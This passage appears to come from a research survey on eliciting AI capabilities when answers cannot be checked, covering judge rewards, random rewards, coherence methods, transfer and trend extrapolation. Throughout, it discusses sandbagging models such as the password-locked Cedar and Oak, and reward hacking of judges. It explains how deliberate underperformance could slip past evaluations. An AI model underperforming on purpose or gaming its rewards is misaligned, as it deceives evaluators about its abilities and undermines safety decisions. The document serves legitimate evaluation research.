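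Models can tolerate surprisingly many random errors in their rewards. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the experimenters had reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30%, so the theory does not predict every model's behaviour.

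Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In a controlled test, a model trained with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python" reached only 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. In another experiment, a model learned that a judge would pass answers beginning "Thought Process:", and 94% of its outputs became exactly that phrase. These collapses are easy to notice, but a research plan that exploits the committee's preference for a certain method could look respectable.

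A judge may test well before training and still have this weakness. Suppose it passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but 1% of wrong answers are persuasive, and it passes 95% of those. Overall, it passes about 11% of wrong answers, which gives a high $J$ of 0.79. Yet persuasive wrong answers earn more reward on average than correct ones, so training may make them common.

### Rubrics

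A rubric breaks a judgement into smaller questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect. This makes the judge's task easier, but evaluators then have to check the rubric as well as the judge.

The studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed found both problems. Measured against a panel of the strongest available models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics. It wrongly refused credit less often, 6.8% and 4.4% of the time respectively. When experimenters trained a model with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%.

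A strong judge showed no such trend, but this didn't guarantee better answers. Other judges, who compared answers without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had apparently learned to satisfy the criteria at the expense of things the rubric left out.

Rubrics also depend on the knowledge of whoever writes them. In one comparison, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, while models trained with rubrics written without those answers scored 32.0. A grader could use a rubric to check whether the research plan has a control group and a realistic budget, but not whether its central hypothesis is correct, since nobody knows.

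Using several judges does not reliably cancel out the errors, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. Judges can also become less reliable as the model they judge improves. One model that checked answers without a key caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and fewer than 1% of those to the easiest quarter, a particularly bad pattern for finding the limit of a model's ability.

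### Gains from random rewards

Even when a model really improves, the judge's rewards may not be the cause. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

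The effect was much weaker elsewhere. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. Researchers disagree about the cause:

- *Memorisation.* Qwen may have seen the test problems before, and training may help it recall them. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B but no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo.
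- *Existing habits.* Shao and colleagues suggested that *clipping*, a limit on how far each update can move the model, favours behaviour that the model already finds likely. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code.
- *Concentration on fewer answers.* *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that the training data in its own experiments was not contaminated.
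- *A poor starting format.* *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination but adds that the measured starting score was probably too low, because the official chat format makes the Qwen base models do much worse.

These explanations have different consequences for an evaluator. If the model remembered the answers, the higher score overstates its ability. If it overcame an unsuitable format, the lower score understated its ability, and random rewards elicited some real ability.

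In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorised. They used OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies saved throughout its training. A copy saved early in *mid-training*, a later stage with more carefully chosen data, scored 13.5% before RL. RL with random rewards raised this score by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs.

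Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to test what a model could learn to do, because the model cannot learn the answers from them. They prove this by noting that if every reward is an independent coin toss and nobody consults the answer key during training, replacing the key with a different one would not change the training.

The prompt still supplies some information. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no result exceeded 23%. The instruction contained no maths to learn from, but it may have prompted the model to practise behaving as if it were solving a problem.

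An evaluator without an answer key would find this method hard to use. Eight runs gained an average of 26.8 points, but most of that gain came from four runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Nobody could have identified those four without grading the answers. Across twelve copies from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a gain of 26.8 points to a loss of 11.8.

The method can also miss much of a model's ability. The copy from the end of the previous training stage started at 2.5% and gained 4.3 points from random rewards but 79.5 points from correct ones. Starting scores were no better at predicting how high a copy could score. Two copies that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

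Random rewards are more useful as a control in a withheld-answer test. The evaluator trains one copy of the model on the judge's scores and another on random scores, then grades both against the withheld answers. If both improve equally, the judge's scores were no more useful than random ones, and the evaluator has no reason to trust them on the real task.

### Majority votes

The last kind of reward needs no judge. The evaluator asks the model the same question many times, treats its most common answer as correct, and rewards each answer that matches.

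Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer can work surprisingly well for a while. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition. At the start of such training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong majority. If a model gives thirty different wrong answers and the majority answer is one of them, the other twenty-nine still correctly receive zero reward.

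This protection disappears as training makes the answers more alike. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the model's measured reward kept rising. Longer runs on large training sets eventually collapsed.

Average success rates can hide lost abilities. In a study of three models, the average stayed flat or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. This matters when estimating the ceiling of what a model can do, because the training may remove rare abilities while making common ones more reliable.

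A majority vote also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. Two research plans will almost never be identical, so an evaluator would have to decide which differences matter.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) look for agreement across different questions. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), uses a model to label a set of statements as true or false, without any correct labels to learn from. ICM searches for the set of labels that makes the most sense together, then fine-tunes the model on them.

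Let $D$ be a set of statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The first part of the score is *mutual predictability*, which measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big).$$

Suppose four statements each have a label. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three labeled statements, the log probabilities add up to $4 \log 0.9 \approx -0.42$. If the labels follow no pattern and each gets 0.5, the total is about $-2.77$. The first set of labels scores higher because it fits a single idea the model understands, which the researchers hope is truth.

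Labelling everything "true" would also be highly predictable. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions $I(D)$, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled true. The full objective is

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

With a thousand statements there are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM searches for a good one step by step:

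1. Give a few statements, typically eight, random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another statement, with a preference for those logically related to statements that already have labels. Give it the label the model finds most likely in the light of the current ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations and choose the one with the highest $U$.
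4. Keep the result if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ falls during the search.
5. Repeat, returning to earlier statements when necessary.

The third step lets a correct new label overturn a group of wrong labels that agree with each other. The fourth step lets the search accept a temporary setback early on, so that it can escape a poor set of labels, and the method then becomes more selective.

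Wen and colleagues compared ICM with training or prompting on correct labels and on labels from people.

| Task | Result of ICM |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: recognise common misconceptions | Matched correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter model; moderately worse with an 8-billion one |
| GSM8K-verification: decide whether solutions to school maths problems are right | Matched correct labels |
| Alpaca: choose the more helpful and harmless response | Beat labels from crowdsourced workers |
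| Author gender: decide which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80%, the same as with correct labels; people scored 60% |
| "Sun" poems: choose the better of two poems | No better than chance |

The result on author gender is the most relevant to tasks beyond human skill. Five people labelled the examples and were right only 60% of the time. Prompting the model with human labels did not bring out its full ability. ICM did as well as correct labels, without help from people or an answer key.

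Wen and colleagues designed the poem test to make ICM fail. They defined the better poem as the one that contained the word "sun", without telling the model. ICM can find a concept that the model already associates with the task, but it can't discover an arbitrary preference. A model asked which research plan is better might choose the most conventional or best-written plan if it associates "better" more strongly with those qualities than with the likelihood of success.

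Matching the performance of training on correct labels does not prove that ICM reached the model's ceiling, since a better method might have beaten both. ICM also only labels existing answers, so to elicit a research plan, an evaluator would first have to use ICM to train a judge of plans, then use RL to train the model against that judge.

Wen and colleagues did something similar with Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a judge on the labels, and used the judge's scores to train a chatbot. On average, the chatbot did as well as one trained with a judge based on human labels. It did better on conversation and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. This shows that ICM can replace human labels in practice, but the chatbot's final scores came from the judge that Anthropic used for another Claude model, which is also fallible.

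### Three challenges for unsupervised elicitation

Wen and colleagues' main tests were unusually favourable to their method. Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks have a balanced mix of true and false examples, a clear answer to every question, and no feature more salient to the model than truth. In February 2026, they published tests that removed each of these advantages.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 models and tried several ways of labelling statements. *Bootstrapped prompting*, a relative of ICM that needs less compute, puts a model's labels back into its prompt and has it label the examples again. Other methods use *probes*, simple formulas that compute a label from the model's internal state. *Contrast-consistent search*, for example, looks for a direction in that state along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores. The researchers also tried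 probes trained on an easy task with known answers. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model.

| Dataset | The difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of GSM8K solutions | One solution, chosen at random, had a professor's support, extra punctuation or a changed tense | Most methods lost over 10 points with the professor, at most 5 with punctuation and at most 2 with tense |
| LIAR: political statements | The prompt asked about factual correctness, but political leaning was easier to notice | All methods except one group of combined probes followed political leaning more than truth |
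| Civil Comments: comments on news sites | The prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but toxicity was easier to notice | All methods except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as much or more |
| Ctrl-Z: sequences of computer commands | 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe | No method scored above 0.75, except a probe trained on an easy task |
| GSM8K mixed with political opinions | The opinions had no correct answer | Every method was nearly as confident about the opinions as about the maths, or more so |

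The score for Ctrl-Z is the probability that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The exception was a probe trained to compare the sizes of numbers, which scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It scored only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, although another method had scored 0.75 with balanced training data.

An unbalanced training set did not always hurt performance. On GSM8K, two kinds of probe did as well or better when every solution in the set was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right.

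Canavan and colleagues measured confidence on the last dataset by calculating how much of the variation in scores came from the maths problems. A method equally confident about both kinds of statement would get 50%, and one confident only about maths would get close to 100%. Every method without correct labels for the task got less than 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well.

Combining many probes helped on some tests, and so did mixing unsupervised methods with training on easier labelled tasks, but neither remedy was reliable.

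All three difficulties would probably affect the ten-year research plan. A model may recognise an approach's reputation more easily than its chance of success, most available plans may be mediocre, and the model may be unable to determine which of two plausible hypotheses is correct. Canavan and colleagues also warn that such failures can go unnoticed. They had the true labels, so they could see that a method's answers followed political leaning instead of truth, but an evaluator without those labels would see only a consistent set of answers.

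### Why coherence can track truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a paper first released in January 2026, offer a theory of when such methods should work. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers $\pi$ as

$$\chi(\pi) = \sum_n \log_2 p\big(\pi_n \mid \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{n-1}\big).$$

This quantity is almost the same as ICM's mutual predictability, except that the model predicts each answer from the earlier ones rather than from all the others. Its negative is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predicted probabilities. Answers that follow from a few general principles need fewer bits than a list of unrelated claims.

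The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most likely answer to each question. In an example from the paper, a model assigns a 30% probability to a person choosing mayonnaise for burgers and 35% to mustard. But people who put mayonnaise on burgers always put it on fries too, so mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30%, while every other combination has at most 17.5%.

Qiu and colleagues then prove a guarantee for evaluators who have some correct answers. Suppose the evaluator has $N$ of them, drawn at random, and chooses a set of answers by balancing fit to the known answers against coherence. If the completely correct set $\pi^*$ has coherence $\chi(\pi^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

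$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\big(-2\chi(\pi^*) + \log_2 e\big) + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

If the correct set takes 100 bits to describe and $\delta$ is 5%, 10,000 known answers guarantee an accuracy of about 80%. With 1,000, the guarantee falls to about 36%, and with 100 the formula guarantees nothing. An evaluator with no answer key has $N = 0$ and also doesn't know how many bits the correct answers would take.

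The theory suggests using a model whose expectations are as close as possible to the truth, so a pretrained language model is a natural choice. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns a lower bound on accuracy in bad cases and does not show that coherence beats other methods in practice. They offer their explanation of why coherence should work without any explicit use of known answers as a conjecture.

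Their experiments also show that pursuing coherence for too long can reduce accuracy. They repeatedly asked a small Llama model to revise its answers to 100 GSM8K problems in light of its other answers. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the average for the best round of each run was 45.9%. Someone without the correct answers could not have known when to stop. An evaluator who took the final score as the model's best possible performance would have underestimated it by about 10 points. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% for the same model under a different testing procedure.

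### When the model under suspicion supplies the signal

ICM's training signal comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own labels, which is a serious weakness if the model may be sandbagging. Suppose a model labels research plans according to a false but consistent theory of the disease. The labels would be predictable from one another and need not contradict each other, so ICM could give them a high score. Fine-tuning would then train the model to apply the theory more reliably.

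The guarantee of Qiu and colleagues would not help in this case, because if the model gives the correct answers a very low probability, those answers take many bits to describe and the result guarantees nothing. Canavan and colleagues did not test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, so their results may be optimistic for such models.

An evaluator could take the signal from an earlier version of the model. Wen and colleagues used pretrained models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. If a model learned to sandbag during assistant training, the earlier version would still give honest labels. But it might lack some of the abilities the evaluator wants to measure, and an outside auditor may not have access to it.

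Rewards could also come from a separate, weaker model. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write honest solutions to difficult maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones, then used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to assess them. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher scores when it assessed each solution separately. But the honest ones scored higher when the researchers used it to measure how well the solutions to related problems fitted together, even though it probably couldn't have solved the problems itself.

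This is encouraging, but the deceptive solutions were wrong, and their errors may have made them less coherent. A sandbagging model could leave out its best idea and produce a second-rate research plan that is entirely coherent and contains no false statements.

A small amount of outside checking may help more. Gupta and Joshi report that correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented majority-vote training from collapsing when the researchers chose those problems carefully. In another study, testing the majority answer with a proof checker gave almost the same average result as training with the full answer key (35.4% against 35.6%). But nobody can check even 20% of a set of new ten-year plans. The evaluator would have to take the checked examples from another task, such as judging old plans or predicting the results of short experiments, and hope that what the model learned there carried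 over to the new plans.

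## Training on tasks that can be checked and testing on tasks that cannot

An evaluator who lacks good demonstrations and rewards for one task usually has plenty for others. Mathematics competitions publish answer keys, and software comes with tests. Training a model on such tasks might also improve its performance on the ten-year research plan, which nobody can check. The argument has three steps:

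1. The evaluator trains the model on checkable tasks until its scores on them stop rising.
2. The training removes whatever was holding the model back, on the target task as well as on the training tasks.
3. The model's performance on the target is therefore close to its ceiling.

Step 2 relies on the *transfer premise* that whatever lowers performance on the target also lowers it on the training tasks, and that training removes this cause from both. Suppose a model performs 20 points below its ceiling on the target. It loses 15 points because it habitually gives up early and 5 because it misunderstands what research plans are for. Training on mathematics may break the habit but probably won't correct the misunderstanding, so a gap of 5 points remains. If the model is holding back only on research plans, the whole gap may remain.

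### Unlocking one domain with demonstrations from another

The best evidence for the transfer premise comes from password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on several domains at once, then fine-tuned them on 512 good demonstrations from only one. The domains were topics or difficulty levels within competition mathematics, subjects within MMLU, or code and mathematics. Average performance across the domains was usually as high as when the 512 demonstrations came from all of them, although on MMLU it depended on the training subject.

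They then gave each domain its own password, and training on one domain still usually unlocked the others. This is a weaker test because the locks were less effective. The models did better than before without the password and worse with it, especially when the domains were difficulty levels, which a model can't easily tell apart.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correctness in general is more salient to a model than correctness in biology. If so, demonstrations of good biology answers teach the model to answer correctly in every domain. But the experiment's design also made transfer likely. The researchers installed all the locks in a single training run that taught the model to imitate weak answers in every domain, so its underperformance probably had much the same cause in each.

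Fine-tuning was not very effective, however, when the demonstrations came from a domain that the locking data had not included, even though the lock itself spread well to new domains. An evaluator doesn't know how a model came to underperform, so they can't tell whether the available demonstrations come from a suitable domain.

### Cedar and Oak

The auditing game gave a clearer example of transfer failing. The blue team trained some models on one task and tested them on another, and Taylor and colleagues extended these tests after the game. The table gives some of the results, including those for the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, which was not sandbagging.

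| Model | Trained on one transcript from | Tested on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Capture-the-flag | 17 |
| Cedar | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Tic-tac-toe | 41 |
| Oak | Reasoning problems | Reasoning problems | 7 |
| Oak | Reasoning problems | Capture-the-flag | 0 |
| Oak | Capture-the-flag | Capture-the-flag | About 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Coding problems | Reasoning problems | 10 |

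Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and training on almost any one of them improved the others. The exception was tic-tac-toe, which produced no significant gains elsewhere. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, and training on other tasks barely improved its score there.

The way the red team made the two models may explain the difference. Cedar's locking data was school mathematics and general text, with nothing from the game's tests, so its underperformance had already spread from one kind of task to others. Oak learned to underperform on synthetic prompts that resembled capture-the-flag exercises. Removing underperformance plausibly works best across tasks where the underperformance had spread, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

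Before anyone trained Oak on a capture-the-flag transcript, its results looked like evidence of a real limit. Training had improved its reasoning but left its capture-the-flag score unchanged. An evaluator who accepted the transfer premise would have concluded that Oak had little capability left to elicit, and would have underestimated its capture-the-flag score by about 35 points.

Training on one task can improve performance on another even when a model isn't sandbagging. For Llama 3.1 8B, training on one coding transcript improved the reasoning score as much as training on a reasoning transcript did.

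The blue team also tried *anti-refusal training*, which teaches a model to give helpful answers to harmful requests. Refusal rates soon fell almost to zero, but no model's test performance improved, and on most tasks it got worse. Earlier experiments had recovered hidden performance with this method. Taylor and colleagues attribute that success partly to training requests that were much closer to the tests. Cedar and Oak were mostly giving poor answers rather than refusing, so reducing refusals didn't address their main problem.

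### From easy problems to hard ones

Most evaluators would choose training tasks that resemble the target but are easier. *Easy-to-hard generalization* means that a model trained on easy problems also does better on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured it by comparing three scores on the same hard questions: $U$ with no examples, $E$ with easy examples and $H$ with hard ones. The *supervision gap recovered* (SGR) is

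$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{E - U}{H - U}.$$

SGR is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones. Unlike the performance gap recovered, it does not count what the model could already do.

On school science, college science, general-knowledge and arithmetic questions, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. In the main experiments, the researchers put about ten examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results on three of the four sets and seemed to do worse on arithmetic. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has and that their difficulty matters little for this, and they don't conclude that the model learned new skills.

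Training on easy examples can work better than training on hard ones if the hard ones contain more mistakes. In one test on science questions, easy examples gave better results on hard questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. This gives an evaluator some reason to train on correct solutions to easy problems rather than doubtful solutions to hard ones.

A larger jump in difficulty weakened the effect. For college science questions, SGR was 74% when the examples came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third-grade science.

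As with the performance gap recovered, an evaluator could work backwards from SGR to estimate what training on hard examples would have achieved, but the estimate would be just as unreliable when SGR is low.

An SGR of 100% does not mean that a model has reached its ceiling, as another study shows. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on the three easier levels of a five-level set of competition problems. With the better of two sets of solutions, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on a test covering all five levels, compared with 35.4% when the training also included hard problems. About 45% of the problems in the full collection are from the easy levels, so if the test had the same mix and the gap came entirely from hard problems, the gap on those problems would be about 6 points.

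The researchers also trained a judge on the easy problems and used it to choose among a model's answers to each problem in the whole test. With 1,024 answers per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%, far above what either kind of fine-tuning had achieved with one answer. Much of this gain came from making more attempts, since a majority vote among 256 answers had already given 46.0% for one model trained only on easy problems. An evaluator who assumed the model had reached its ceiling because easy and hard demonstrations worked almost equally well would have underestimated it by a wide margin.

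Sun and colleagues found that judges trained on easy problems generalized to hard ones better than the models that wrote the answers. Using such a judge as the reward for reinforcement learning sometimes beat training on all five difficulty levels with an answer key. This is promising for an evaluator who has questions without answers, because the judge can provide rewards on the target task itself. But mathematical solutions at every level consist of steps that a judge can assess in much the same way. It is less clear what a judge could learn from short experiments that would help it assess a ten-year plan.

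### Later tests of easy-to-hard generalization

Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues mostly relied on human ideas of difficulty, such as school grade or competition level. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead worked out which questions are hard for language models, using published results from thousands of them. In their formula, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

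$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability, and a 27% chance when the question is one unit harder. Fitting the formula to all the results at once gives estimates of each model's ability and each question's difficulty.

Kordi and colleagues divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, and trained seven models on one group at a time. Gains were largest on groups similar in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap widened. Sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. On a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half.

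They think earlier studies may have overestimated transfer because human difficulty ratings poorly match how hard questions are for models. The number of steps in a solution correlated moderately with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems (0.49) and hardly at all on another (−0.08). The "hard" questions in the earlier studies may therefore have included many that were easy for models.

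The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two sides measured different things. SGR compares easy training with hard training. Kordi and colleagues measured only the improvement over the starting model, and did not test a model on the group it had trained on. Their models, with at most 14 billion parameters, had already been through instruction training, which may have left less to elicit. When they found almost no improvement on a set of school science questions, transfer may have failed, or there may have been little room to improve. A lack of room to improve is a harder explanation to accept where scores fell below the starting score.

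Other tests suggest that the form of a task can matter more than its difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easier planning problems improved performance on harder ones with every method except plain SFT. When the same procedures appeared in a different form, transfer was almost zero or negative, although a two-stage training programme improved it. This suggests that training on competition problems may transfer poorly to research plans, which require some of the same reasoning but take a very different form.

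In *MetaLint* (2025), transfer depended on the instructions. The researchers trained a small model to find violations of coding rules that software can check automatically, then tested it on harder, hand-selected rules. The training worked when each prompt specified the rule to look for. When the researchers instead paired the same 50,000 examples with a general request to find problems in the code, the model scored 0% on the hard rules under strict marking. An evaluator can write out a coding rule, but research plans are hard to check partly because no one can write out what makes them succeed.

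### What a withheld-answer test can detect

Transfer can fail because the hard task needs an ability that the easy tasks don't. For example, practice on short proofs may not teach a model to organise a long one. Transfer can also fail because the model treats checkable tasks differently, even though both kinds of task need the same ability. Taylor and colleagues describe a model that performs well when answers are easy to verify, because it may be in training, but keeps sandbagging on other tasks. In both cases, scores rise on the training tasks but stay low on the target task.

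A withheld-answer test is well suited to detecting a difference in ability. To do this, the evaluator withholds the answers to a hard task and trains the model on easier ones, as Hase and colleagues did in their experiments. The findings of Kordi and colleagues suggest that the jump in difficulty should be as large in the test as in the real case, and that the test needs more than one set of questions.

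Matching the jump is difficult, though. Kordi and colleagues needed to know which models had answered a question correctly to place it on the difficulty scale, and nobody knows this for the research plan. The evaluator would have to rely on human judgements of difficulty, which were the weak point of the earlier studies.

The test is much worse at detecting a model that underperforms only on tasks that cannot be checked. Every rehearsal task can be checked, so such a model would perform at full ability on all of them, and more rehearsals of the same kind would only add to the evaluator's false confidence.

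However, the model has to judge from the prompt whether a task is checkable. An evaluator could exploit this by using tasks that look uncheckable but have answers the evaluator has kept private. For example, a laboratory that had finished a long experiment without publishing it could ask the model to plan the research or predict the result. If the model did much worse than on openly checkable questions of similar difficulty, the evaluator would have a reason to investigate, although a lack of ability could produce the same pattern. If it did equally well, that would be some evidence that it does not hold back on everything that looks uncheckable, but would not rule out a model that, like Oak, responds to the subject or format of one particular task.

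### Reading the score on the target

If the transfer premise is true, training on other tasks can narrow the elicitation gap, but the evaluator still has to find out how well the model does on the target task. For the ten-year plan, the evaluator may get the model to do its best and still have no way to tell how good that performance is.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper about using AI to do safety research, discusses the same difficulty. It calls a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success, and *hard to supervise* if human judgement of the results is also systematically flawed. Developers could train a model on easier tasks and rely on it to generalize to the hard ones, but they would have to predict how well it generalized because they could not evaluate the hard tasks directly.

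The experiments on easy-to-hard generalization avoid this problem by using checkable tasks as stand-ins for uncheckable ones. Hase and colleagues needed correct answers to their hard questions, and they warn that their findings may not apply to unsolved scientific questions. Canavan and colleagues, whose stress tests found no reliable easy-to-hard method, likewise scored every method against true labels, which would not exist for a real task beyond human ability. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) studies whether reasoning learned from checkable rewards carries over to tasks that a program can't check. Its "hard-to-verify" training problems are mathematics problems whose answers come in flexible formats, and a person with the answer could still mark them.

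Training a judge on checkable tasks, as Sun and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem either. The judge would score each research plan, but the evaluator would have to assume that the judge's accuracy carried over from the checkable tasks, and this assumption about transfer is just as hard to test as the other.

Transfer has one advantage over rewarding the model for the committee's ratings. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on human approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If the evaluator trains the model only on checkable tasks and asks the committee to rate the finished plans, the elicitation does not teach the model to exploit flaws the committee tends to miss. The committee may still overlook an excellent plan, and the model may have learned to be persuasive during its original training, but the committee's ratings should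 be less misleading than if the model had trained on them.

Transfer is most useful when an evaluator can score the target task but can't easily train on it. A laboratory that can check only a hundred of a model's predictions is in this position. If training on other tasks raises the share of correct predictions from 40% to 55%, the earlier score probably understated the model's ability, though with samples this small the evaluator can't be sure by how much. If the share stays at 40%, the model may have reached its limit, or it may be holding back as Oak did.

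## Extrapolating from earlier models

An evaluator who can score a task but doesn't trust a model's result can compare it with the results of earlier models. Suppose five successive models got 20%, 28%, 35%, 43% and 50% of a laboratory's predictions right, and a sixth, trained with more computing power, gets 40%. A straight line through the earlier scores predicts about 58%. The shortfall is a reason to look for a broken test, a poor prompt or sandbagging, though it doesn't identify the cause.

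Now suppose the sixth model gets 57%. The evaluator may be tempted to conclude that its ceiling cannot be much higher, because a model that could reach 90% would be far ahead of its predecessors. This turns the trend into an upper-bound claim, which needs much stronger support. A false alarm about a low score costs some extra testing, whereas a false upper bound could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The claim has four premises:

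1. Evaluators fully elicited the earlier models.
2. The scores are a sound measure of the ability in question.
3. The new model continues the curve that the earlier ones followed.
4. Someone can score the target task.

If evaluators missed part of every earlier model's ability, their measurements are lower bounds, and a trend line fitted to them predicts only the next lower bound. A new model's score may fall exactly on that line because evaluators missed the usual amount of its ability.

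Evaluators already use trends when judging risk. The cyber template treats smooth improvement across a model family as evidence against sandbagging. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it called the result "on-trend" and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

### Fitting the line

An evaluator can plot earlier scores against the computing power used in training, against release dates, or against a measure of general ability. General ability works as a predictor because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models to show that a small number of underlying abilities can account for performance on many tasks. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn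 computing power into those abilities. With a single ability $z$, the relationship is roughly

$$z = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad s = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z),$$

where $C$ is the computing power used to train the model, $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe its family, and $s$ is its score on the task. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The choice of predictor affects which sandbagging models stand out. In the auditing game, Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, so its score there would probably have looked low for its general ability. Cedar copied a much smaller model on many tests. It might have looked like an ordinary weak model on a plot against general ability, but its scores would have been suspiciously low for a model with 70 billion parameters. An outside auditor may not know a model's size or training compute, and so could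 catch Oak but miss Cedar.

For an upper bound, the central line is not enough even if it fits well, since about half of new models should land above it. The evaluator needs a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the next model's result with a stated probability. For a straight line fitted to $n$ models, the 95% interval at a new point $x_0$ is

$$\hat y(x_0) \;\pm\; t_{n-2}\, r\, \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}}.$$

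Here $\hat y(x_0)$ is the value on the line, $r$ measures how widely the earlier models scatter around it, and $\bar x$ is the average of their positions $x_i$. The multiplier $t_{n-2}$ comes from standard tables and is about 2 for many models but 3.2 for five. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter and $1/n$ for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term accounts for uncertainty about the slope and grows as the forecast goes further ahead.

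### How far ahead forecasts have reached

Ruan found that the performance of models such as GPT-4 on *agent* tasks, where a model acts over many steps using tools, could be predicted from simpler benchmarks. Some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly also followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be estimated from small models alone. However, predicting a new model's agent performance this way requires its scores on the simpler benchmarks. The prediction is useful for noticing a strangely low score on one task, but a model that sandbags on all the benchmarks would also lower its predicted score.

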